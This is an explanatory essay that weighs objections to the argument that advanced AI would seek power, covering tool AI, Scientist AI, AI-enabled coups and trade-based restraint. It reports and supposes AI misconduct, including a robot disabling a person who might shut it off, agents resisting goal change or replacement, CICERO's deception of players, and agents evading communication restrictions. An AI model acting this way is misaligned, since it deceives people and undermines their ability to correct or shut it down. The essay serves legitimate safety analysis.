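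Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that AI systems never had to compete to survive and reproduce, so they have no survival instinct and none of the impulse to dominate that comes with it. LeCun has since pointed out in interviews that the wish to dominate doesn't correlate with intelligence even among animals. Orangutans are very clever but live mostly alone and have little interest in ruling one another, while wolves are less clever and care a great deal about rank. The cleverest people also aren't usually the ones who most want to be in charge.

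Pinker, like Bostrom, thinks that intelligence doesn't determine what an agent wants. He finds this comforting because a brilliant machine needn't want to rule us, but Bostrom is alarmed that it needn't care about us either.

The main reply to Pinker and LeCun is that instrumental convergence does not require a wish to dominate. Russell argued this in a public debate with LeCun and Zador on Facebook in 2019. He imagined a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee, in a world where a person might switch it off and where the robot can press a button that switches off the person. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the person will interfere, and that the coffee arrives if he doesn't. The robot succeeds 99% of the time if it leaves the button alone and 100% of the time if it presses it. If pressing the button carries no penalty, the best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing it, even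 if the robot has no survival instinct and no dislike of the person.

LeCun answered that once the coffee has arrived, the robot has no further reason to protect itself. He also thought that people would have to be extraordinarily stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards. This is a sensible answer, but it depends on engineers being careful, whereas his earlier argument depended on machines lacking an instinct. Russell could agree that safeguards would help and still doubt that engineers will think of the right ones. For example, if they penalise the robot for pressing the button, it might lock the man in the kitchen instead.

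Still, the evolutionary argument weakens part of the popular fear. People often enjoy power for its own sake and cling to it when it does them no good. A machine without that desire would seek control only when the benefits to it outweighed the drawbacks, and would have no reason to humiliate anyone or to hold on to power out of pride. Penalties might therefore work better on it than on a dictator, as long as someone could still impose them.

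### Pinker and Alexander in the autumn of 2026

Pinker has long criticized these fears harshly. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quoted him as saying that such discussions are "unmoored from evolutionary biology" and from psychology and real AI. On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, lost patience and challenged him to a public debate.

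Pinker (2026) refused six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in Quillette. He wrote that formal debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He apologised for any accidental offence and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, but stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the paperclip maximiser.

*哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, a summary of a report in The Decoder by the Chinese technology site IT之家, says Steven Pinker rejects scenarios like the paperclip maximiser because they confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. The paperclip maximiser is an odd example of that confusion, since it wants only paperclips. IT之家 also points out that the story assumes a system that madly pursues a single goal, and that assumption is much easier to attack. Pinker had attacked it in *Enlightenment Now*, where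 he argued that intelligence includes weighing conflicting goals against one another, so a machine that ignored everything except paperclips wouldn't be very intelligent.

Yet an agent can only weigh the goals it has. Someone who doesn't drink can choose a holiday by price and weather, ignore the hotel's wine list, and still be reasoning well. Similarly, an agent could be superb at balancing speed, cost and risk while giving people no weight at all. Pinker's better point, which Thorstad also makes, is that real systems probably won't have just one goal. That leads back to the question of what the other goals would be.

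Alexander replied in an open letter of his own. He agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable. He then went through Pinker's arguments in order, starting with the complaint that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. Pinker argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

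Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point the series will pass human beings. He says his case needs nothing more philosophical than that. He reminded Pinker that in 2022 they had discussed whether larger models would stop failing at sums like adding one trophy to two. Pinker had guessed that they wouldn't, but they did. Alexander also cited research finding that a single factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in AI models' test scores. For example, a model that is better at translation is usually also better at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

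Alexander made the same point with a joke paper from 2017 that purports to prove machines can never be larger than people. The paper argues that size isn't one thing, because a snake is long but not tall, and a bubble has a large surface but hardly any substance. Yet a cruise ship is bigger than a person. Alexander accepts that AI systems are currently better than people at some tasks and worse at others, but he expects continued progress to make them better than people even at the tasks they now do worst.

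Alexander has a much stronger case than Pinker on whether AI will keep becoming more capable, and Pinker's doubts about earlier models now look mistaken. But a common factor in test scores doesn't show that a very intelligent system could do without experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is. Nor does it show what the system would want. Someone could accept the whole cruise ship argument and still agree with Thorstad about domination.

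Pinker (2026) returned to the subject at length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* The essay opens with one of the endings of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped write in 2025. In that ending, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, and then it kills nearly everybody with biological weapons.

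Pinker clearly expects readers to find this passage ridiculous, and many will, but it also gives the AI's motive. The AI has been covering the land with factories and solar panels, and it kills the remaining people because it finds them "too much of an impediment". That motive doesn't require a wish to dominate, or even a dislike of people. The story may well be far-fetched in its speed, its weapons or how smoothly the AI succeeds, but it doesn't contain the mistake Pinker attributes to the doom scenarios.

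Pinker and Alexander also disagree about how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance at between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review of the exchange, has Pinker call such figures "moods with decimal points". Christiano similarly called any such number, including his own estimates, a subjective opinion. That is a reason to distrust precise figures but not to favour low ones, since "almost zero" would also be subjective.

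Pinker has conceded more than the tone of the quarrel suggests. According to IT之家, he admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't foresee how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. Robbins observes that both men think AI is dangerous and should be regulated, but neither wants a ban.

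Pinker's concession about recklessness is the most damaging to his case. In 2018 he had thought it absurd that engineers clever enough to build such a machine would be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it first. LeCun's reply to Russell depended on the same confidence in engineers. If companies release powerful agents recklessly, the absence of a primitive urge to dominate is less reassuring, because both arguments also relied heavily on engineers to keep the machines safe.

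### Intelligence, promotion and keeping one's goals

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the argument is logically flawed, whatever AI systems turn out to value, because it uses two notions of intelligence. The claim that AI could become superintelligent and escape our control depends on general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis requires only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to an end. The conclusion doesn't follow unless "intelligence" means the same thing throughout, and in that case they think at least one of the premises is false.

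*The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, by Notes from the Circus, points out that Bostrom defined intelligence in roughly the instrumental sense, as skill at finding means to an end. Müller and Cannon would then ask whether a machine with only that skill could defeat humanity. A chess program has it, but evaluates only positions on the board. A machine that could rethink every other problem could surely also reconsider its goal of making paperclips.

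The mathematician Olle Häggström defended the standard argument against Müller and Cannon in the same year. The strongest defence is that a machine can think about its goals without changing them. A historian may understand a religion better than most believers do without ever wanting to join it. Similarly, a machine that needs to predict people would have to understand their morality, but it could still ask whether paperclips are worthwhile and conclude, by the only standard it has, that they are. People revise their goals when they reflect, but generally because of other things they care about. If a machine has a muddle of goals, as people do, reflection might change those goals a good deal. Müller and Cannon are right that nobody can assume its goals would stay the same, though the goals might as easily get worse as better.

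In *Promotionalism, orthogonality, and instrumental convergence* (2025), Nathaniel Sharadin asks what it means for power to "promote" a goal. He considers two views, that an action promotes a goal by making it more probable and that it does so by fitting the goal in the right way. He argues that neither supports the frightening conclusions drawn from instrumental convergence.

A great many actions "help" achieve a goal in the sense that they make success more likely than doing nothing would, yet nobody would choose them. Suppose a robot has no chance of getting its owner a coffee if it stands still and a 98% chance if it walks to the café and pays. If it tries to seize the café, the police will probably stop it, and its chance is 60%. Seizing the café is better than standing still, but no sensible robot would do it because paying is more likely to get the coffee.

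Defenders of the argument reply that an agent doesn't need the concept of promotion, because it only has to compare its options and take the one with the highest expected utility. For the coffee robot that means paying, but for a system that no police force could stop it might mean seizing the café. This reply saves the argument but makes convergence a claim about goals combined with particular abilities and circumstances. Defenders therefore have to show that control would be the best option available, not merely better than nothing.

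In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute the claim that a rational agent would try to keep its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to whatever goals it has. Suppose that on Monday a man wants to learn the piano, but by Tuesday he no longer wants to and doesn't practise. He never neglects the means to the goal while he has it, so giving it up wasn't irrational.

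The best reply is the earlier example of the father and the pill, since he makes his choice while he still loves his children. An agent that judges the future by its present goals will usually resist a change to them, whether or not giving in would be irrational. Southan, Ward and Semler may therefore be right about what rationality demands, but the danger from agents built this way would remain.

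Their objection also does not apply to survival and resources, which help an agent achieve its current goals. But the dispute about whether an agent would protect its goals from change matters to developers. If a capable system could let people change its goals without resisting, its makers could find and correct mistakes in those goals.

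## The objection that narrow and non-agentic systems pose much less risk

Omohundro imagined a chess robot that would fight anyone who tried to switch it off. Real chess programs have been stronger than any human player for about twenty years, and none of them has resisted being switched off.

A chess engine searches some way ahead through the legal moves, scores the positions it reaches, and plays the move with the best score. It can represent only arrangements of pieces on 64 squares. If someone switched off the phone it was running on, the engine would lose the game, but it cannot represent that way of losing or act to prevent it, because the power switch is not part of any position and no legal move affects it. A thousand times more computing power would make the engine better at chess but would not change this limitation.

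So a drive to win is not enough for the convergence argument to apply to a system. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, roughly defines the relevant agents as AI systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. A chess engine does not fit this definition because its goal is inside the game.

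The chess engine is harmless because it lacks the knowledge and the means to acquire resources, not because its goal is small. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky from about 1990. Minsky said that an agent that wanted only to play the best possible chess could serve that goal by turning every resource it could reach into chess-playing machinery. A system that had the engine's goal but also understood electricity and money, and could act on them, would be Omohundro's robot.

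### CICERO, a deal-maker confined to a board

Chess is an easy case because it involves no bargaining. CICERO, a program that researchers at Meta built to play Diplomacy, is a much harder one. In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and they are free to break their promises. Winning is very hard without allies and often hard without betraying one of them.

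*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes CICERO's design. CICERO first predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far. A planning program then looked for moves that would do well against those predictions without straying too far from how people play. It also chose moves for the other player that would be useful to CICERO. A language model trained on messages from about 40,000 online games wrote a message to fit both sets of moves, and filters removed messages that were nonsense or would damage CICERO's position.

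CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. Its average score was more than double theirs, and it finished in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game.

The researchers tried to make CICERO honest by having it write messages that matched its plans at the time, and Meta described it as largely honest and helpful. *AI deception* (Park, Goldstein, O'Gara and colleagues, 2024) disputes that description. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England believed it. Another time, CICERO went offline for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it claimed to have been on the phone with its girlfriend.

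CICERO had no goals outside the game of Diplomacy, though it was close to the popular fear of an AI that bargains well, feels nothing for the other side and plays to win. Real people read its messages, so it could in principle have asked one of them to keep the server running. But its planner compared only moves in Diplomacy, and the value it put on a message depended only on the game.

CICERO, an AI system that plays the board game Diplomacy, shows that a system can be skilled at bargaining, deceptive and indifferent to people without trying to gain power outside the game. It is poor evidence about a system that combines the same skills with knowledge of the wider world, including what servers are.

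### Four limits that people run together

People who call an AI "just a tool" may mean that it works on only one subject, that it has no goals, that it doesn't plan far ahead, or that its task has an endpoint. Each of these properties blocks a different step of the convergence argument.

| Limit | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope: the system knows about and acts on one domain | Seeing that money, computers or control over people would help, and finding a way to get them | Ruthless behaviour inside the domain |
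| No goal: the system does not act to bring about any outcome | The claim that power would be useful to it, since the power would have nothing to serve | Wrong or harmful answers, and people who act on them |
| Short horizon: only results in the near future count | Paying now for security, savings or trust that bring a return later | Grabs that pay at once |
| Bounded task: the job has an end, with limits on what the system may spend on it | Seeking more and more resources | Cheating to finish the job |

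A short horizon would remove some of the timber-buying agent's incentives to misbehave. The agent was willing to spend £30,000 to make itself hard to replace because it expected to lose £200,000 over the year otherwise. If its score counted only the current week, the expected loss would be less than £4,000, so it would leave the records readable. It would also have no reason to deal honestly for a year to cheat later. It might still send a mill a false complaint if the refund would arrive by Friday.

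Bounding a task takes more care than it seems to, because the bound has to cover the time and resources used as well as the result, as in Yudkowsky's cauldron example.

A system can have one of these limits and lack the others. Drexler uses the example of machine translation, which requires knowledge of subjects as varied as chemistry, sport and history to be done well, although each task ends with the sentence. CICERO's knowledge was limited to Diplomacy, but it had a goal and planned for the result of the whole game. A climate model makes predictions a century ahead but has no goal.

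*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats narrow knowledge, a restricted set of actions and a short planning horizon as separate ways to make an AI safer. Engineers can therefore combine them, which is worth doing because each can fail. An engineer who thinks a system is safe because it is "narrow", when only the length of its task was limited, may not notice when somebody gives it a longer task.

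### Tools that display and services that finish

Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made the first well-known proposal to build AI without agency. He helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, and people kept asking him to assess the institute, now called MIRI. The institute hoped to work out how to build a "Friendly" agent, whose goals would be compatible with what humans want. Karnofsky thought that if anybody switched on an all-powerful agent of this kind, the chance of disaster would be above 90%, even if a hundred experts had checked the theory. He wanted people to consider building tools instead.

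Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which compares routes, scores them and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. He described an agent and a tool as two sets of instructions that both begin by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, whereas the tool explains the calculation to a person. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, as they can in most software, they can leave the execution out.

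Karnofsky expected people to object that a tool would need to act to gather information. He answered that it could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more. Others had told him that teams racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that people that reckless would be unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness either. The remedy, he argued, was security measures to prevent people from launching such agents.

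This proposal depends mostly on the display step. *Tools versus agents* discusses an AI that, asked to prevent human suffering, finds two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Anyone shown those two plans would choose correctly. But if a plan for a national water system runs to 10,000 pages, the summary could leave out a side effect that nobody thought to ask about. Karnofsky may be right that a tool has no reason to trick its user, but such an omission can still badly mislead the user.

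*Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool AI looking for the best plan may recommend that its controller let it act. The tool will consider all the resources its controller has, and the cleverest of these is the AI itself. It would only recommend this plan, but a controller who had learned to trust its recommendations might well agree.

Drexler extended the idea from a single tool to all of advanced AI. In his picture, which he calls comprehensive AI services, people get superhuman abilities from many systems that each do a particular job, such as translating a book, designing an engine or proving a theorem. Some of these systems develop new services. AI could then improve very fast, as in older stories about a machine that rewrites itself, but the improvement would come from an automated research industry, without any single system having to be in charge.

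Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to argue against instrumental convergence. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, then a superhuman intelligence can have the goal of translating one sentence. A translation system that stopped to acquire extra resources would be slower and more expensive, so its developers would replace it. He thinks instrumental convergence applies to goals of indefinite scope and duration, and that people rarely need to give an AI such goals.

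He also doubted that competition would force people to hand over their most important decisions. Speed matters in trading and on the battlefield, so machines will take over much of the detailed control there. But strategic decisions are slower and have higher stakes, and people can read an AI's advice before making them.

Drexler still wrote that somebody would probably build a general agent unless others actively prevented it, and that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents. In a later post, which *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes, he said that he did not mean to disregard concerns about agents and took their importance for granted.

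### The Scientist AI

Karnofsky's tool needs software in which programmers can separate the calculation from the action. They can't separate the two so neatly in a modern language model, and its makers can't be sure that it has no goals. Drexler thought engineers could constrain even opaque systems from outside by limiting their information, resources and tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, wants to build a new kind of system that doesn't acquire goals.

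Bengio argues that both stages of a chatbot's training can teach it things that people do, including lying and protecting themselves. The chatbot first learns to write what people write, and companies then train it further to produce answers that people like. He and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain what people write and do without imitating them. If a seller writes that his timber is sound, a language model learns that sellers say this. A Scientist AI should consider possible explanations for the claim, such as that the timber is sound or that the seller wants to get rid of it. When a buyer asks about the timber, the system should give the probability that it is sound, regardless of what a seller would say.

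The design has two parts. A world model produces theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. The answer averages over the theories, giving each one a weight according to how well the evidence supports it:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid \text{data}) = \sum_{t} P(t \mid \text{data})\,P(\text{answer}\mid t)$$

Suppose a batch of beams has cracked. The system assigns a 70% probability to damp storage as the cause and 30% to a faulty saw. The next batch has an 80% chance of cracking if the cause is damp and a 10% chance if it is the saw. The overall chance that it cracks is therefore 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59%. A system that considered only the likelier cause would predict 80%, which is too high.

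The difficult part is keeping goals out of a predictive system, because a prediction can change what it predicts. A forecast that a candidate will win may help her win, so a system rewarded whenever its forecasts came true might learn to make self-fulfilling ones. Bengio and colleagues propose training the system on an objective that doesn't depend on its effects in the real world, and asking it for predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence.

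They claim that their training objective has a single best solution, so more computing power should bring the system closer to honest probabilities. They contrast this with experiments in which larger versions of current models were more prone to deception. The property is attractive if it holds, but it describes an idealized system. A real network gets limited training and data, and could settle on something that only resembles the right solution.

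Bengio and colleagues see three uses for the system: helping scientists, helping to build more advanced AI safely, and guarding agents that other people have built. As a guard it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action *a* causes harm, and would allow the action only if

$$P(\text{harm}\mid a) \le \varepsilon$$

where *ε* is the risk people are willing to accept. This limit has to be very low for a busy agent. If it is one in a million and an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, all of them just inside the limit, the chance of harm is about 1% every day.

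LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025, is trying to build the Scientist AI. In a non-technical LawZero overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say that agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. They say each comes in degrees, and they want to increase intelligence while limiting goal-directedness and affordances.

LawZero has so far made more progress on the theory of its system than on building it. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), it published a mathematical framework in July for a system that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources it would need to train and evaluate core components at scale. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying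 to save the world from AI*, described LawZero as a humble nonprofit with a startup vibe. By then, the companies LawZero hopes to influence were selling agents to the public.

### Why people build agents anyway

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that this would happen for reasons of economics and intelligence. The economic argument is that a person who checks every action becomes the slowest part of the process. Suppose a tool takes 50 minutes to prepare a timber order and a manager takes 10 minutes to approve it. If *h* is the manager's share of the original time and the tool becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

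$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

With *h* at one sixth, a tool that is 100 times faster makes the whole process less than six times faster. An order still takes ten and a half minutes. If the firm lets the system place its own orders, each one takes half a minute. With a faster tool, keeping the manager in the process therefore slows it by a larger factor, even though she works as fast as before.

The person approving the orders may also stop being much use. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people played with help from chess engines. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. By about 2007, the mistakes increasingly came from the person, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Someone who approves thousands of good orders will also get worse at spotting a bad one.

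Gwern's argument from intelligence is that an agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always choose just to give advice. It can also choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think about a question. Systems that make these choices learn more from less data and computation.

This argument proves less than the economic one. Many of Gwern's examples are choices inside a computation, such as which part of a picture a network examines most closely. A network can make such choices very well without having any goal in the outside world, so making them gives it no reason to seek power. Bengio and colleagues also argue that a system can design good experiments from its probabilities alone, and that a person can then run them. They may be right about much of science, but this approach would not help a firm that wants its orders placed quickly.

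It is also very easy to turn a predictor into an agent. For example, a programmer can tell a language model that it buys timber for a furniture firm, show it the latest prices and ask what to do next. The model replies that the firm should email a certain mill. A short program sends the email, adds the mill's answer to the text and asks the model again. The model needs no retraining and still only produces text, but the model and the program together pursue a goal over many steps. Tarsney likewise says that language models are not particularly agentic on their own but can become part of a larger system that is.

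Whether an AI is a tool thus depends partly on what people connect it to. This is also true of a Scientist AI, because someone could repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to raise a firm's profit margin and have each answer carried out automatically. The design is meant to prevent a system from developing goals by accident, but it can't prevent a person from giving it one.

Companies now also train models to work well inside the loop. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, repeats the book's argument that training makes AIs more driven, and adds that engineers can't make them docile just by wanting to. How driven they become depends on the training. The supplement is plainly right that companies have a commercial motive to build agents, because customers want them.

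Sales figures support this. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, to the general public in May 2025. *Anthropic acquires Bun as Claude Code reaches $1B milestone* (2025) reported that six months later the product's revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year. Anthropic's February 2026 funding announcement put the figure above $2.5 billion. Wider adoption was slower. *The state of AI in 2025*, based on a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in the summer of 2025, found that 23% of companies surveyed were expanding their use of agents in at least one part of the business and another 39% were experimenting. In any single function, such as marketing, no more than 10% had got beyond experiments.

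*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction?* revisits Karnofsky's claim that we should picture advanced AI as a tool by default. That prediction looked good in 2022, when ChatGPT only answered questions, but it looks much worse now. Drexler's prediction has held up better because he always counted agents among the services people would want. Most agents on sale do an assigned job and then stop, which is closer to his bounded services than to a machine with a plan for the indefinite future.

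Those jobs are getting longer, though, which weakens two of the limits. An agent that works for a month has to plan for the whole month, and it has a reason to avoid being interrupted before it finishes.

### Whether many services could add up to one agent

A collection of services might be unbounded even if each service is bounded. But Drexler thinks people assume far too readily that a system made of intelligent parts must behave as a single agent. Services can compete for the same job, or one can criticise what another proposes. Secret cooperation between them is fragile if any one critic could expose it, and Drexler thinks engineers can make it very difficult by using many different systems, giving each only the information it needs, and wiping its memory between tasks.

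This is a good answer to the fear that separate services will conspire, but a firm may join them together on purpose. The furniture maker might buy separate services to forecast prices, negotiate, make payments and compare suppliers, each of which finishes its task and stops. The firm might then add a scheduler that repeatedly checks the quarter's margin and decides which service to run next. The four services are as harmless as before, but together with the scheduler they form the purchasing agent.

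The number of parts in a system matters less than whether something selects their actions for their effect on an overall result. A scheduler does this, but a market of rival services mostly doesn't. Drexler accepts that a whole economy still tends to gather resources and improve its technology without anybody planning it, but he compares this to a plant growing towards light and warns against mistaking it for a will. He also accepts that agent-like behaviour could emerge from services unintentionally, and that researchers need to learn when this happens.

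### People as the missing agent

Even if an AI system has no goals of its own, the people who use it do. Drexler says that it would be natural for human organisations to pursue Bostrom's convergent goals with the help of AI services, and he lists the empowerment of bad actors among the risks of his own proposal. For example, a general who wants to rule a country usually lacks enough people who will do what he says, and AI services could do that work instead.

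Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Seizing power over a state has always required the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, and coups often fail because some of them refuse. If AI systems could do these people's work, a small group or even one person would need much less cooperation to seize power.

They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company might give its systems a secret loyalty that lasts as they spread through the government and the armed forces. Or a small group might have exclusive access to the best AI for designing weapons, breaking into computers or planning strategy.

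Personal and secret loyalties mostly require agents, since the AI has to do the work of soldiers and officials. But those agents needn't seek power for themselves, and they could obey their master perfectly. Exclusive access is dangerous even when the AI is purely a tool. Karnofsky's program would only calculate the best way to take the capital and explain it clearly, but the general's men would then carry out the plan. An honest Scientist AI could also be useful to the general, unless somebody had set it to refuse such questions.

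Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies forbid their systems to help with coups, including one by the company's own executives, and let outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties. They also want several parties, rather than just one, to have access to the most powerful capabilities. Making an AI less agentic would not provide any of these safeguards. It can even make a human seizure of power easier, because soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and replacing them with tools that have no goals would remove that obstacle.

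## The objection that trade, law and rivals would restrain a stronger system

An AI agent that set out to control society would start with no money, property or legal standing, and would run on computers owned by someone else. It would face armies, courts, banks and many other AI systems. Some critics think such an agent would fail, however strongly it pursued control. Others think it would do better by dealing with people than by fighting them, and would be intelligent enough to recognize this.

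### Whether intelligence brings power

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute and written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case for doubting that a clever machine would easily become a powerful one. They class AI with electricity and the internet as a normal technology and expect it to change a great deal, but they reject the habit of treating it as a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

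The argument depends on the difference between intelligence and power. People today have much the same brains as people 20,000 years ago, yet they can cross an ocean in a day, because they have inherited better knowledge and tools. AI adds to those tools, and people can use it too. An AI trying to take control would therefore have to defeat people who had AI of their own.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI could far exceed human ability in the skills a takeover would need. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained human teams at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. But many steps towards power, such as hiring an engineer for a well-paid job, don't require anyone to act against their own interests.

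Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that AI abilities need not stop at the human level. They cite the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. But Go has exact rules and a program can play itself millions of times, while nobody can practise overthrowing a government that way. Christiano thinks this may not be enough to protect people. In his interview with Patel, he discussed why a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that left people little chance of controlling it.

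Even very capable AI takes time to change the world. Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that so many bottlenecks lie between a capability and its effects, good or bad, that the effects will take decades. A hospital that buys a brilliant diagnostic program still has to connect it to its records, train its doctors and settle who is liable for mistakes. This convincingly explains why firms adopt AI slowly. It is less convincing about an agent that breaks in, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, because such an agent can act without the firm adopting it.

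*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor have said where their own view of AI as a normal technology might fail. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, written after the summer's incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) looked for a middle ground between AI safety researchers, who mostly saw a crisis of alignment, and cybersecurity specialists.

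The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman give a different reason to doubt that a cleverer planner would win. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), they argued that cleverness helps less the further ahead one has to plan, because small unknowns grow until they swamp the forecast. Suppose a planner's uncertainty about a country's politics doubles every month. A rival whose first picture of the country is *k* times more accurate can then see further ahead by only

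$$\log_2 k \ \text{months}$$

which is a little over three months if the picture is ten times better, and ten months if it is a thousand times better.

Barak and Edelman therefore expected AI to have its greatest advantages in work with quick, clear feedback, such as writing code. People could use AI for that work and keep the long-range decisions for themselves. A machine that schemed for years would be competing with people who had AI's help, and its advantage would be mostly in short tasks.

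However, a plan to gain power may not need a long forecast. A sailor can cross an ocean without knowing next week's wind by adjusting her sails along the way, and an AI that thinks faster than people could adjust its plan more often than they do. In *Comments on "Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?"*, the political writer Hanania changed his mind on a related point in 2023. He had argued that intelligence brings diminishing returns, and had pictured an AI working its way up through ordinary politics. His readers convinced him that removing people could be much easier than governing them, since it takes far less prediction. This matters most for an agent that is indifferent to people and doesn't need their help.

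### Whether rival systems would protect people

Several companies build powerful AI, and each runs many copies. If one system tried to take control, the others could lose resources they wanted for their own goals, so they would have reason to resist it even if they cared nothing for people. Any war that followed might have people and AI systems on both sides.

If the systems conspired instead, as Shulman feared, people could exploit the weakness Drexler saw in secret alliances by offering a reward to the first member that exposed the plan. The amount of rivalry depends partly on which systems are involved, since copies of one model may have nothing to compete over. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that OpenAI's agents used an old wiki site to communicate with one another during testing, despite restrictions on doing so.

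Even real rivalry protects the weak only under certain conditions. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals in the eighteenth century, and each feared that another would grow too strong. Between 1772 and 1795 they dealt with this by dividing Poland among themselves. Rival AI systems might prevent any one of them from ruling everybody and still agree on a division that left people with very little. People would be safer if at least one strong system wanted them to do well, or benefited when they did.

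### The case for trade

Strangers who deal with each other usually have mostly different goals, but they seldom rob one another, partly because the law lets them make bargains they can rely on. Fighting also uses up resources, whereas trading partners can keep doing business. An AI that wanted paperclips could sell its work and buy a great many of them.

A machine better than people at everything might still have reason to buy from them. The economist David Ricardo made a similar argument about nations in 1817, using the principle now called comparative advantage. The gains from trade depend on what each side gives up to make a thing, rather than on who makes it faster.

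Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 designs or carry out 100 inspections, while a person can produce one design or carry out two inspections. The AI is better at both, but it gives up one design for each inspection it carries out, while the person gives up only half a design. If the person does two inspections and trades them for 0.75 designs each, she gets 1.5 designs for an hour in which she could have made one. The AI also gains, because it gives her 1.5 designs instead of giving up two to do the inspections itself.

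Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein build on this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They note that an AI today cannot own anything or enforce a promise, and that people may switch it off whenever they like. It therefore has little to lose by attacking them. People know this, which gives them a reason to switch it off first. The invented scores below illustrate these incentives.

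| | People leave the AI alone | People try to shut it down |
|---|---|---|
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 3, people 3 | AI 0, people 5 |
| **AI attacks people** | AI 5, people 0 | AI 1, people 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The AI scores more by attacking, and people score more by trying to shut it down, whatever the other side does. Both sides therefore end up with 1, although each could have had 3.

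Salib and Goldstein propose giving suitable AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. Their aim is to keep humans safe, whether or not the systems deserve rights for their own sake. With those rights an AI could sell its work and keep the proceeds, so peace would be worth more to both sides. Suppose trade raises each side's score for peace from 3 to 6. An AI that expects people to leave it alone then gets 6 by leaving them alone and only 5 by attacking.

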